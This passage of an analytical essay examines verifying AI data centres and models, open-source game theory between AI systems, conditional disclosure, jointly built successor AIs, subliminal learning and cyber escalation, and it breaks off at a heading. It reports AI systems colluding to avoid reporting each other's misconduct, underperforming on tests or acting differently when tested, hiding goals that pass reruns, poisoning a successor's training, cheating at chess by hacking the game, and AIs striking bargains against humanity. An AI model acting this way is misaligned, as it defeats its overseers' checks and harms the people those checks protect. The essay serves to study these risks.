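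In December 2025 Nvidia announced technology that could meet some of the bill's requirements, but in March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could meet them. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Evidence that convinces Washington that Nvidia can check on its chips also gives Beijing more reason to wonder what else the company can do to them.

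The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the bill in March 2026, and by November Congress was considering whether to include it in the annual defence act, whose final text was due in December. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the committee's version accepts "periodic" on-site audits as one way to comply and does not require surprise visits. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the criticism is sound, because the sampling formula works only when the host cannot predict what the inspector will check, and a smuggler who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

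The dispute concerned chips that one country sells to another. Taps could cause a similar dispute because an inspector's device would sit inside the host's data centre. Cankaya warns that attackers could rehearse on replicas of the verification equipment or try to compromise the inspectors and guards. The design limits the damage a hostile tap can do, but a host that remembered UNSCOM would still worry about the people installing it.

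### Which claims these designs can check

| Claim | How an inspector could check it | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A declared data centre did only the work it reported | Taps, hashes and random reruns, with power measurements as a cross-check | Designs and small pilots. No full system exists. |
| A particular model produced a particular answer | A rerun or a zero-knowledge proof, compared with a hash of the weights | Feasible for samples. Proofs for the largest models are still too expensive for wide use. |
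| A training run used the declared code and data | Reruns of selected stages | Much harder, because there is more data to capture and each step depends on earlier ones. |
| There are no undeclared data centres | Location checks, satellites and espionage | Taps and proofs cannot help. |
| A model passes an agreed test | Running the test in a protected chip or a sealed facility | Possible now between parties that trust the hardware. The model may underperform on purpose. |
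| A model has no hidden goals | No reliable method | Inspectors can keep the weights secret while they look, but may not find anything. |

These designs are best at checking claims about how much computation took place at a known site and which model did it. Both have exact answers that another machine can reproduce. Rerunning the computation can show that a model with a certain hash gave a certain answer to a certain question, but not why the model gave it. A model with a secret loyalty would pass this check because its answers do come from the declared weights.

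A sealed facility would still help an inspector investigate the goals of a rival's model. The inspector could use white-box methods without getting a copy to take home, which removes much of the danger of inspection by consent. But the methods would work no better than they do in the open, where auditors often miss hidden behaviour and sometimes suspect models that have none. Reducing the results to a single yes or no would create another problem, because a government accused of hiding something would want to see the evidence, which the facility is designed to keep inside.

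Deterrence also works differently when the deception comes from the model itself. Another commenter on Cankaya's draft pointed out that the threat model includes only two groups of people, and that a misaligned AI might not be deterred by the risk of detection. The AI's owner could comply with every rule, submit every record and pass every rerun without knowing anything was wrong.

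## AI systems inspecting one another

The rivals may also be AI systems with conflicting goals, rather than governments or companies that own such systems. Most of the research on this case is mathematics about very simple programs, but it is central to the dilemma because it is about what two rivals could achieve if each could read the other completely.

Unlike a government dealing with a foreign leader, an AI system that obtained a copy of its rival could test thousands of offers on the copy, find the worst deal it would accept, and propose that deal to the original, which would not know about the tests. An inspector might also, in principle, read a rival's goals from its weights, though human auditors have often missed the hidden goals of much smaller models. The two systems may have no court or other shared institution to enforce a bargain, especially if their owners do not know about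 it. Herz originally described the same condition, in which no authority stands above the parties.

### Programs that read each other's code

The hopeful result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, once and at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. In this version, when a player defects, that player gains one point and the other player loses two.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
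|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | You get 0, the other gets 3 |
| You defect | You get 3, the other gets 0 | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you score one more by defecting. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, although they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Promising to cooperate does not help if nobody can enforce the promise.

In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it chooses. Consider a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both get 2. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a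 program equilibrium. The players can cooperate without a court, repeated dealings or goodwill because each program can read the other.

The solution is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that a trivial change to one program, such as an added comment, would make the other defect. Two AI systems from different developers would not have identical code.

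In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) replaced the search for identical code with a search for proof. They called the field open-source game theory. One of their programs, DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one. Another, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect.

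Two copies of DUPOC cooperate if the limit on proof length is high enough, while two copies of CUPOD, which looks friendlier, defect. The DUPOC result is surprising because the search for a proof seems bound to fail. Each copy could prove that the other will cooperate only by proving that the other finds a proof that the first will cooperate, and so on without end. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics, around 95 per cent expected the search to fail.

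The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Let *p* be the statement that the two DUPOCs cooperate. Their code ensures that if a short enough proof of *p* exists, they will find it and cooperate, which makes *p* true. Anyone who can read the code can therefore prove "if *p* has a proof, then *p*". By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this sentence can also prove *p* itself. A version of the theorem for proofs of limited length ensures that the proof is short enough for both programs to find. The same argument applies to two CUPODs, with *p* as the statement that they defect.

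Critch and colleagues extend this to human institutions. Two organisations may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well, even though each would defect if it could confidently predict that the other would. If they open their workings to each other, their reasoning about each other may lead them into conflict. Critch and colleagues therefore advise institutions that expect to become transparent to adopt DUPOC-like policies first. No real institution follows a rule as simple as either program's, so this is a warning about a possible risk, not a prediction. It still gives reason to doubt the assumption that rivals would be safer if they could see more of each other.

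### What the proofs demand

No opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when it has proved that the opponent will too. It cooperates with many programs besides its own copies. A probabilistic version looks for proof that the other program will cooperate with probability at least *q*, and if it finds one, cooperates with probability *q* itself. Two copies of this version both cooperate at least 2*q* − 1 of the time, or 80 per cent if *q* is 0.9.

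But DUPOC cooperates only when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. It defects against a well-behaved opponent whose code is too tangled to analyze, just as it would against a hostile one. Neural networks with billions of weights are among the hardest programs to analyze, and nobody can yet prove how a frontier model will behave in a negotiation. The limit on proof length matters too. A CUPOD that can consider only ten-character proofs will cooperate with a program that always defects, because proving that the program defects takes more than ten characters. Raising the limit makes the search slower. With the simplest method, which tries every string in alphabetical order, search time grows exponentially with proof length, though better methods exist.

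Critch and colleagues listed ten open problems, including what happens when DUPOC meets CUPOD. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved that problem with a computer-checked proof in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DUPOC's code turns it into CUPOD. In the paper's formal system, the same swap turns every proof into another proof of equal length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. Since no opponent can exploit DUPOC, it must be the one that defects. It gets 3, while CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, gets 0.

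It is not known whether DUPOC would cooperate with a program that defects only against CUPOD. That program would cooperate with DUPOC, but to prove this, DUPOC has to show that the program searched for a proof that it was facing CUPOD and found none. Proving that a search found nothing can take longer than the search itself, and whether DUPOC's limit is high enough depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Someone trying to confirm that a model has no hidden goal faces a similar problem, because they also have to show that something is absent.

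### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

These results all depend on the assumptions that the code each program reads is the code that will run, and that showing it does no harm. Both assumptions can fail in the cybersecurity dilemma, because a rival that can tamper with systems can also show one model and run another, and it may be reading code to find weaknesses.

Duclaux and colleagues prove what happens when the first assumption fails completely, so that each player can change what its program does without changing anything the other side sees. The outcomes that deterministic programs can sustain in equilibrium are then exactly those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. If your program cooperated because of what it could observe of mine, I could gain a point by substituting a program that looked the same but defected. Black-box testing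 has this weakness whenever a model can distinguish tests from real use. The hashes and reruns engineers have designed for data centres would help, but they depend on buildings, guards and agreed equipment, which two AI systems might not control.

Partial information about one another may be enough for programs to cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues gave each of eight simple programs a set of probabilities for which program it was facing. Each cooperated only if it was likely enough to be facing a program it would cooperate with if it knew the opponent's identity. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed. They also simulated populations in which higher-scoring programs became more common.

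In one set of simulations, when the programs required 80 per cent confidence, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47 per cent transparency, but at 48 per cent full cooperation became possible and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent confidence needed 7 or 14 per cent transparency, depending on how the researchers produced the signal. Those that required certainty needed full transparency.

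These thresholds come from eight toy programs and one set of payoffs, so the figures would not carry over to real systems. The pattern is plausible, though, and discouraging for the rivals with the most at stake, because a system that expected one mistake to destroy it would demand near certainty and so need to see nearly everything.

Cooperation between AI systems is also not always good for people. Duclaux and colleagues study the prisoner's dilemma as a model of collusion. If a company uses one AI system to report another's misconduct, mutual cooperation means that neither reports the other. According to their results, letting each system see more of the other makes this more likely.

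### How disclosure can be exploited

Showing its code does DUPOC no harm in the prisoner's dilemma, because a reader learns nothing it can use. That assumption is much less safe for a system with secrets. *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines why advanced AI systems might fight even when some deal would leave both better off. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most of what people can.

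One cause of conflict is private information. Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* explains that each side knows its own strength and willingness to fight better than its rival does, so one may gamble that the other will back down. Economists have an argument, called unravelling, for expecting rivals to reveal such information voluntarily. The strongest party proves its strength so that weaker ones give way. The next strongest must then prove its strength too, or others will assume it is weaker than it is, and so on down the line.

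Unravelling can stop when the evidence of strength also reveals a weakness. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries that claim the same territory. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a vulnerable site in one of two places, and inspectors who came to assess the army would find out which.

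An example with invented numbers shows how this leads to war. Suppose the territory is worth 1, and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Country 2 would win with probability 0.8 if it is strong and 0.2 if it is weak, so war is worth 0.7 to a strong country 2 and 0.1 to a weak one. Country 1 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that country 2 is strong. If it offers 0.7 of the territory, country 2 will accept whether it is strong or weak, and country 1 keeps 0.3. If it offers 0.1, a weak country 2 accepts, leaving country 1 with 0.9, and a strong one fights, leaving country 1 with an expected 0.1. The low offer is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, to country 1. Since this is more than 0.3, country 1 makes the low offer, and the two go to war if country 2 is strong.

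A strong country 2 could prevent the war by admitting inspectors. Country 1 would then raise its offer to 0.7, which is no more than country 2 expects from fighting. But country 1 would also learn where the vulnerable site is. Suppose that if country 1 launches a surprise attack on that site, it gains 0.1 and country 2 loses 0.3, but if it attacks the wrong place, it loses 0.2. Before the inspection, country 1 would expect to lose 0.05 by attacking. Afterwards, it would be certain to gain 0.1. Country 2 would end up with 0.4 instead of 0.7, so it keeps the inspectors out and fights.

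AI systems may face a severe form of the transparency–security trade-off, because a rival that inspects a system's weights to learn how willing it is to fight also learns how to mislead it and how little it would accept in a deal.

### Disclosure on conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side disclose its secrets only if the other is committed not to exploit them. In the example, country 2 would admit inspectors only after country 1 had committed to leave the vulnerable site alone and accept a particular split. If country 2 is strong, a split that gives it 0.8 and country 1 0.2 leaves each country 0.1 better off than war would.

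In the general scheme, each party submits a device that reads the other devices and determines what to disclose and how to act. It discloses only to a party whose device will disclose in return and carry out the agreed action. If one party's device differs from the agreed one, the others disclose nothing to that party and punish it. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can sustain any efficient outcome (one where no party could do better without another doing worse) that gives each party at least what it could secure while the others punished it. Without conditional disclosure, this is not true in general.

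Devices that wait for each other could wait for ever. Caspar Oesterheld had earlier found a way round this for programs that simulate each other. With a small probability ε the program cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise it runs a simulation of its opponent and copies what the opponent does. Each layer of simulation has a chance ε of being the last, so two copies with ε at 1 per cent go about 100 layers deep on average and then cooperate. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this method to disclosure. The unconditional steps leave a small opening for cheats, who can gain at most

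*u*[(1 − ε)^−2 − 1]

where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1 per cent, that is about 2 per cent of *u*. The programs must also be unable to tell how many layers deep they are. One that recognised a simulation could cooperate there and defect in reality, just as a model that recognises a test can.

The proposal requires each side to show that the code it shared governs what it does, a problem the proposal was supposed to treat as already solved. Sharing the code may also reveal the secrets it contains before any condition applies. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the code for strategy separate from the code for private information. This separation is easy to imagine in ordinary software but hard to imagine in a neural network, whose weights mix everything together.

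They also suggest that each AI place a copy of itself in a secure box. The copies inspect each other fully but can report only what both sides' devices allow, and if either tries to send out more, the box deletes its contents. This resembles the AI inspector that the host erases after its verdict. The two sides would not need a mediator, but they would still have to agree on whose hardware to trust.

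Finally, the commitment has to last, so that an AI that has learned its rival's weaknesses remains unable to exploit them, even through a successor or an undeclared copy. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing strategies or source code may be impractical, and that different systems' commitments may be incompatible. DiGiovanni and Clifton largely accept this. They write that no current institution or AI system is transparent enough, and that independently trained networks may not be able to understand each other's commitments unless their developers coordinate.

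Clifton concludes that rational agents who fail to disclose conditionally must be unable to do so, since those who can always have an efficient equilibrium available. This is right within the model, but agents may still fail to reach an agreement that is available to them. For example, two systems might each commit in advance to taking at least 60 per cent of a territory, which would rule out a split even if both were honest. Clifton recognises this danger and adds that small improvements in the ability to make commitments could worsen it, because a system whose threats are more believable may make more of them.

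### Building a successor together

Rival AI systems that cannot inspect each other might avoid the need to by designing a new system together, watching each other build it, transferring their resources to it and shutting themselves down. Clifton calls one version a "value handshake", in which two AGIs build a successor whose goal is to act according to their treaty. Neither needs to work out the other's actual goals, because those stop mattering once the old systems are gone. Both have also seen the new system's code.

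The idea appears in AI 2027, a fictional forecast from 2025. In one of its endings, the American and Chinese governments believe they have made peace in 2029 with the help of AI advisers, but their superintelligent systems have made a bargain with each other. The systems' joint successor, Consensus-1, inherits the misaligned values of both. A follow-up, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), starts with three American companies almost level in the race. A reader's comment on the LessWrong copy describes how Consensus-1 would enforce the treaty. It would limit one AI to a quarter of the resources of space and another to half, leave the rest to be distributed through human institutions, and send robotic police after violators. These are stories, so they offer no evidence that such a system could be built to both sides' satisfaction, but they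 do show that a successful agreement between AI systems could be a disaster for everyone else.

When two rivals build a successor together, much of the tampering problem moves to the construction process. Both would have legitimate write access to the data, code and machines, whereas an inspector needs only read access. If the successor is a neural network, either rival could try to poison its training, and the other might not detect this by reading the data. The more capable rival would have the advantage, since it could plant things that the other could not find.

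Building a successor together still helps, because the rivals would have to watch one project for a limited time instead of every system either had ever built. The successor would hold no secrets belonging to only one side, so both could examine its weights for as long as they liked before handing anything over. They could also write parts of it, such as the rules for dividing resources, as ordinary code, which is far easier to check than a trained network.

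Two older problems would remain. Each side would have to believe that the other had shut down, even though it could have kept a hidden copy of itself. The two sides would also have to agree on how much weight the successor gives to each side's goals. That depends on who would win a fight, which is the private information they had hoped not to disclose.

Time may be the most serious obstacle. Clifton points out that designing a more transparent successor could be slow, and a system that diverted effort to it might fall dangerously behind. Early AGIs might also be able to start a destructive conflict before they could design successors or examine a rival's workings. If abilities arrive in that order, the handshake will not be available when it is most needed.

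### What the inspector may pick up

Inspecting a rival may also change the AI that does it. The files it reads may contain instructions written to mislead it, and if it learns from the rival's outputs, it may pick up traits it did not intend to acquire. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls, and had it produce sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student was more likely to name the teacher's.

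An AI system might train a model on a rival's outputs to study or imitate the rival. If subliminal learning worked under those conditions, reading the outputs for suspicious content would not protect against it. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) found the same effect when the training data were faithful paraphrases of ordinary text. The student model's preference for dolphins rose by 19 percentage points when the paraphrased text covered unrelated subjects, and by 18 points even when it contradicted the preference.

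However, this happens only under narrow conditions. The student has to train on the material, not just read it, and teacher and student usually have to start from the same base model. In the original experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Even with a shared base model, the effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, tested it on models with public weights. LoRA saves computation by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. The effect was strongest when the set of added weights was medium-sized, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the standing instructions that came before each conversation. In one case, a Qwen model named the wolf as its favourite animal about 9 per cent of the time before training and 50 per cent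 afterwards, but only 13 per cent when the researchers removed the standing instructions used in training. They concluded that this was an unstable way to pass on behaviour. Their title may be too strong, because the effect was reliable in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

Later experiments showed that more kinds of behaviour can pass between models, though not to different base models. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at a chess task that it could win only by hacking the game, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to hack in 58 per cent of games, compared with 11 per cent for the same model without this training. A backdoor also partly transferred. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name, and the student did so for 23.5 per cent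 of such prompts but never for male names.

Closer access sometimes increased the risk. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher had learned to imitate a small random neural network. A student trained on the teacher's text learned only the format of the answers, while one trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words learned part of the skill. An inspector with white-box access can see those probabilities, but an ordinary customer often cannot.

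Two frontier systems from rival countries would seldom share a base model, so this form of contagion is unlikely between them. A jointly built successor is more worrying. If its builders started from one side's weights to save time, that side's system could supply innocent-looking training data that carried its traits, and the shared base would make the successor more likely to acquire them. Starting from newly randomised weights would remove that advantage, but not every risk. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a related attack that works across model families. A cautious inspector would therefore keep a rival's outputs out of its own training, and run any experiment that required learning from them on a separate copy that it could discard.

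## How mutual probing could escalate and what restrains it

A government that treats a discovered probe as a threat, as premise 5 predicts, can respond in many ways, such as changing its passwords, breaking into the intruder's networks, or attacking. If it breaks in, the two sides may probe each other more and more during years of peace. If it discovers the probe in a crisis and fears that an attack is coming, it may strike first. The evidence about these two processes differs, and rivals could compete gradually for decades without either ever striking.

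### Gradual growth in peacetime

A simple model, invented for illustration, shows when probing levels off. Each year, each side makes two probes whatever its rival does, plus *b* more for every probe the rival made the year before:

probes this year = 2 + *b* × the rival's probes last year

Suppose each side makes 2 probes a year, plus *b* more for every probe its rival made the year before. If *b* is below 1, both sides settle at 2 ÷ (1 − *b*) probes a year. For example, if *b* is 0.5 and each side begins with 2 probes, each makes 3 the next year, then 3.5, and eventually settles at 4. If *b* is 1.2, the numbers grow without limit.

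| Year | Probes by each side if *b* = 0.5 | If *b* = 0.9 | If *b* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.4 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 8.2 | 14.9 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 13.0 | 51.9 |
| 20 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 373 |
| In the long run | 4 | 20 | No limit |

When *b* is 0.9, probing rises every year for decades even though it will never pass 20. An increase in probing therefore doesn't prove that it is out of control. But probing that has levelled off can still be dangerous. If each probe had a one-in-1,000 chance of accidentally causing a serious crisis, the yearly risk would be about 0.8 per cent with two rivals making 4 probes each, and about 4 per cent with 20 each.

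The two sides may also react differently, and then the result depends on the product of their values of *b*. If a nervous government answers each probe with 1.5 of its own and a calmer rival answers with 0.5, the product is 0.75, and the nervous government settles at 20 probes a year and its rival at 12. If the calmer side's figure rises to 0.7, the product passes 1 and probing keeps growing. One restrained government can therefore stabilise a rivalry, but only if the product stays below 1.

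A government can react only to the probes it discovers. One that discovers 20 per cent of them and answers each discovery with three probes of its own has a *b* of 0.6. If better monitoring raised that share to 40 per cent, *b* would rise to 1.2. Better monitoring could therefore make a rivalry worse if protection did not also improve.

In *Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation*, Healey and Singh (2025) apply control theory, the engineering study of feedback, to the problem. Their "gain", the ratio of feedback to stimulus, is close to *b*. They think gain is probably more important than lag, the time between a provocation and the response. Lag also worries them, because a government may not recognise an attack as a reply to something it did years earlier and never considered provocative.

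In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) examine the security dilemma in cyberspace. They distinguish negative feedback, which pushes a system back towards where it started, from positive feedback, which pushes it further away. They compare a system with negative feedback to a well-built car that forgives a novice's mistakes, and one with positive feedback to an old car on an icy road, where a touch of the wheel can start a skid. They tentatively conclude that cyber conflict favours positive feedback.

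Their main evidence is that countries have expanded their cyber forces and carried out bolder operations. The American military's central cyber force had no members in 1988, 25 in 1998, more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018, by which time many other countries had created cyber commands. The foreign hackers who broke into the Obama and McCain presidential campaigns in 2008 kept what they found to themselves, but in 2016 Russia released stolen emails to influence the election. Some of the growth was clearly a reaction to other countries' attacks. Iran's hackers had concentrated almost entirely on dissidents until the American and Israeli worm Stuxnet damaged the country's enrichment plant, and Iran then raced to build up its abilities.

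Healey and Jervis reject the alternative explanation that the world had far more computers to attack in 2018 than in 1988. They note that governments repeatedly gave their rivals' audacity as the reason for their own build-up, and that stealing emails was already routine in 1998. This is good evidence that states react to one another, but it cannot show how strongly, because a *b* of 0.9 would also have produced decades of growth.

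Other researchers doubt that there is much reaction. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them," Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen concluded in a Cato Institute study described by Marks (2019) in *The Cybersecurity 202*. If they are right, *b* is near zero. But such studies depend on public incidents, and Healey and Jervis point out that very few people know about both the attacks their country has suffered and those it has carried out. President Trump reportedly gave the CIA more freedom in 2018 to attack Iran and Russia. Any Iranian or Russian attack since then might have been a reprisal, but outside researchers would have counted it as unprovoked. The public record therefore probably makes *b* look lower than it is.

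American strategy since 2018 has been based on the assumption that pressure makes rivals back off. Cyber Command continually disrupts adversaries' operations inside their own networks, an approach it calls persistent engagement. Healey and Snyder (2026), in *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, accept that this may burden adversaries but doubt that it will bring lasting stability.

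### How AI could change the rate

Building on Healey and Jervis, Hoffman gives three ways machine learning could strengthen positive feedback. Knowledge of a rival's system becomes more valuable, as in poker, where the best move depends on the opponent's hand. States have reason to break in sooner, because the methods most likely to succeed also need the earliest start. Offence and defence also become even harder to tell apart, because merely interacting with a defensive system may yield enough information to defeat it.

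In the model, the first two changes mostly raise the baseline of 2, since they are reasons to probe regardless of what the rival does. Doubling the baseline doubles the level at which probing settles but cannot make probing grow without limit. The third change is more dangerous because it raises *b*. A target that cannot dismiss even a series of queries as harmless will react to more of what it sees.

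Hoffman also expects attackers to take more risks. They might put a backdoor in an open-source project to reach a well-protected system, which would also expose many civilian systems. To avoid detection, they might use malware that operates without human control and spreads beyond its target. If a state secretly weakened the defences of a rival's power grid, someone else might attack through the gap, and the rival might blame the state that made it.

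Other features of frontier AI could also raise *b*. A shortage of skilled hackers limits how many probes a government can launch in reply to one, but copies of an AI agent could investigate hundreds of systems at once with little effort. If agents also answered intrusions without waiting for an official to decide, a false alarm could provoke as much probing as a real attack. Faster replies would speed up escalation even if *b* stayed the same. With *b* at 1.2, the number of probes in the model rises from 2 to almost 52 in ten years, but if the rivals' machines replied daily, it would take ten days.

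Fear that a rival will gain a decisive lead could contribute most to escalation. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) calculate that AI systems that sped up AI research tenfold would fit a decade of progress into a year. A government that believed its rival was about to do this would be more alarmed by every probe it discovered, because the probe might be the rival's last preparation before pulling ahead.

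Other effects of AI could lower *b*. Healey and Singh suggest that AI could find and repair software flaws automatically and detect attackers sooner, though they decline to predict whether these benefits will outweigh attackers' use of AI. A government that has copied a rival's model can study it for months and may not need to return until the rival trains a new one. If automated probes become constant, governments may also stop reacting to each one, much as companies ignore the strangers who scan their networks every day. AI will very probably raise the baseline, but it could either raise or lower *b*.

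### Pre-emption in a crisis

Thomas Schelling, an economist who worked on nuclear strategy, described how two parties who both want peace can end up fighting. His example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) is a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

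Suppose a country loses nothing in peace, 4 units in a war it starts, and 10 in a war its rival starts. It does better to strike than to wait only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 40 per cent, because 10 × 0.4 = 4. If new weapons make surprise so effective that the country loses only 1 unit in a war it starts, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and a government that puts the chance of attack at 12 per cent will strike. Its rival can do the same calculation, so it also has a new reason to strike first, even though neither government's aims have changed.

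An option to attack an AI system can also expire, because an input that fools a rival's model may stop working when the rival retrains it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of war if it waits, and that it would lose 5 in a war if it could use the option and 10 if it could not. Using the option now would make war certain, for a loss of 5. If the option will last, waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3, so the government waits. If retraining is about to remove the option, waiting has an expected loss of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so attacking now looks better.

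This pressure arises only when war already seems likely. With the same numbers, a government that thought the chance of war was below 50 per cent would wait in both cases. Healey and Jervis likewise expect the danger to arise in acute crises, which they call the escalation inversion. Cyber attacks seldom kill anyone and victims can often undo the damage, which makes them a fairly safe outlet in quiet times. In a crisis, the same qualities tempt governments to launch a cyber attack when they would never launch a missile. Healey and Jervis compare the attacker's position to Japan's in 1941, when it had torpedoes that worked in shallow harbours and the United States had not yet prepared for them.

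They add that leaders' beliefs about cyber weapons matter more than the weapons' actual capabilities. James Miller, formerly the Pentagon's third-ranking official, told them that the incentives to open any military conflict with a significant attack in cyberspace and outer space "are enormous". A country that boasts about its cyber weapons but defends its own networks poorly gives an opponent the most reason to attack first.

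Hoffman identifies further pressures from machine learning. A government with no inside knowledge of its rival's AI may rush to break in when a crisis begins, because it would need time to design an attack or retrain its own defences. If the rival discovers the intruder, it may have no quick way to check whether its defences still work. A defender that finds a serious, hard-to-fix flaw in its own model might even attack before anyone can exploit it. But delay can also be stabilising, because a government that needs weeks to prepare an attack cannot retaliate in a fit of anger.

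### How governments have responded so far

Healey and Jervis usually side with the pessimists, but they accepted that no state had publicly answered another state's cyber attack with military force. The best-known use of force against hackers was Israel's 2019 air strike on a Hamas hacking cell, but Hamas is not a state, and Israel gave enough warning for the building to be empty. In 2025, Healey and Singh still wrote that conflict had kept intensifying within cyberspace without escalating out of it. Premise 5 is therefore true only in a limited sense, because states have answered intrusions with new cyber commands, better defences and intrusions of their own, but very rarely with force.

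Cyber attacks have sometimes replaced violence. In June 2019, after Iran attacked oil tankers and shot down an American drone, Trump cancelled air strikes that might have caused about 150 casualties. He approved a cyber attack on Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond violently. Healey and Jervis call this effect pressure release.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan attribute the restraint to the weapons themselves, which they call imperfect tools of escalation. A government may not have a suitable attack ready when a sudden crisis begins, and the effects are uncertain and often small. Using an attack also reveals the flaw it depends on, which the victim can then repair. The victim has few military responses that would seem proportionate. In a later analysis for the Atlantic Council, Lonergan adds that ambiguity about who is responsible can give both governments time to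 settle a crisis short of war.

Some survey evidence suggests that people regard cyber attacks differently from other attacks. In an experiment they described for Good Authority, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked almost 1,100 Americans to read about an imaginary attack on the country's critical infrastructure, varying its severity and whether the enemy used hacking, air strikes or nuclear weapons. When the attack killed thousands of people, 42 per cent supported retaliating with air strikes after hacking, compared with 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one.

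The 13-point gap between hacking and conventional attack is evidence that the means matters as well as the damage. But 42 per cent is a large minority, and Kreps and Schneider acknowledge that people may be unable to imagine a cyber attack that kills thousands. Healey and Jervis interpret the finding more darkly, arguing that if Americans would not take a surprise cyber attack very seriously, an enemy has more reason to try one.

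Jensen and Valeriano ran a larger survey, reported in the Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019). They asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of the United States, Russia and Israel to advise an imaginary country, Green, in a crisis over disputed territory with its rival, Purple. Both countries had nuclear weapons. Respondents fell into four groups, depending on whether the crisis began with a cyber incident and whether Green had cyber responses available.

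| Recommended response | United States | Russia | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-escalate | 39.0% | 51.0% | 47.1% |
| Respond in proportion | 51.2% | 33.2% | 47.4% |
| Escalate | 9.9% | 15.8% | 5.5% |

Few people in any country wanted to escalate. Jensen and Valeriano conclude that cyber operations are not inherently escalatory and can offer a way out of a crisis. Comparing the groups gives weaker support for this than the totals do. Outside Russia, neither a cyber incident nor the availability of cyber responses made much difference to whether people chose to escalate. Among Russians, about 53 per cent chose to de-escalate when they had cyber options and 49 per cent when they did not, a small difference in groups of 500. The best evidence that cyber options offer a way out comes from the Americans, 110 of whom recommended a show of military force when they had no cyber options, compared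 with 66 when they did.

*Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018), published in The Monkey Cage, describes an earlier study by the same researchers that combined a wargame with a survey of 800 people. About 52 per cent chose to de-escalate, 30 per cent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 per cent preferred offensive options. A later experimental wargame, in Jensen, Valeriano and Whitt's *How Cyber Operations can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (2024), also supports the view that having cyber options can calm a crisis.

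Officials have also been cautious in war games. Schneider examined games the American government held between 2011 and 2016 and found that players used offensive cyber weapons only after conventional strikes had begun, partly because they feared nuclear escalation. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, she noted that players also held back after cyber attacks, whichever enemy they faced. She thought this restraint might be peculiar to the United States, since a country with superior conventional and nuclear forces can absorb a cyber attack.

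*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a more worrying result from a wargame with 580 players. Some teams were given a way to hack the other side's nuclear command system, and some were told that their own system was vulnerable. Fear of being vulnerable did not push players into using nuclear weapons first, but players who could hack the other side became overconfident and planned more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. This supports the use-it-or-lose-it argument better than it supports Schelling's account of mutual fear.

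### Whether the record applies to AI

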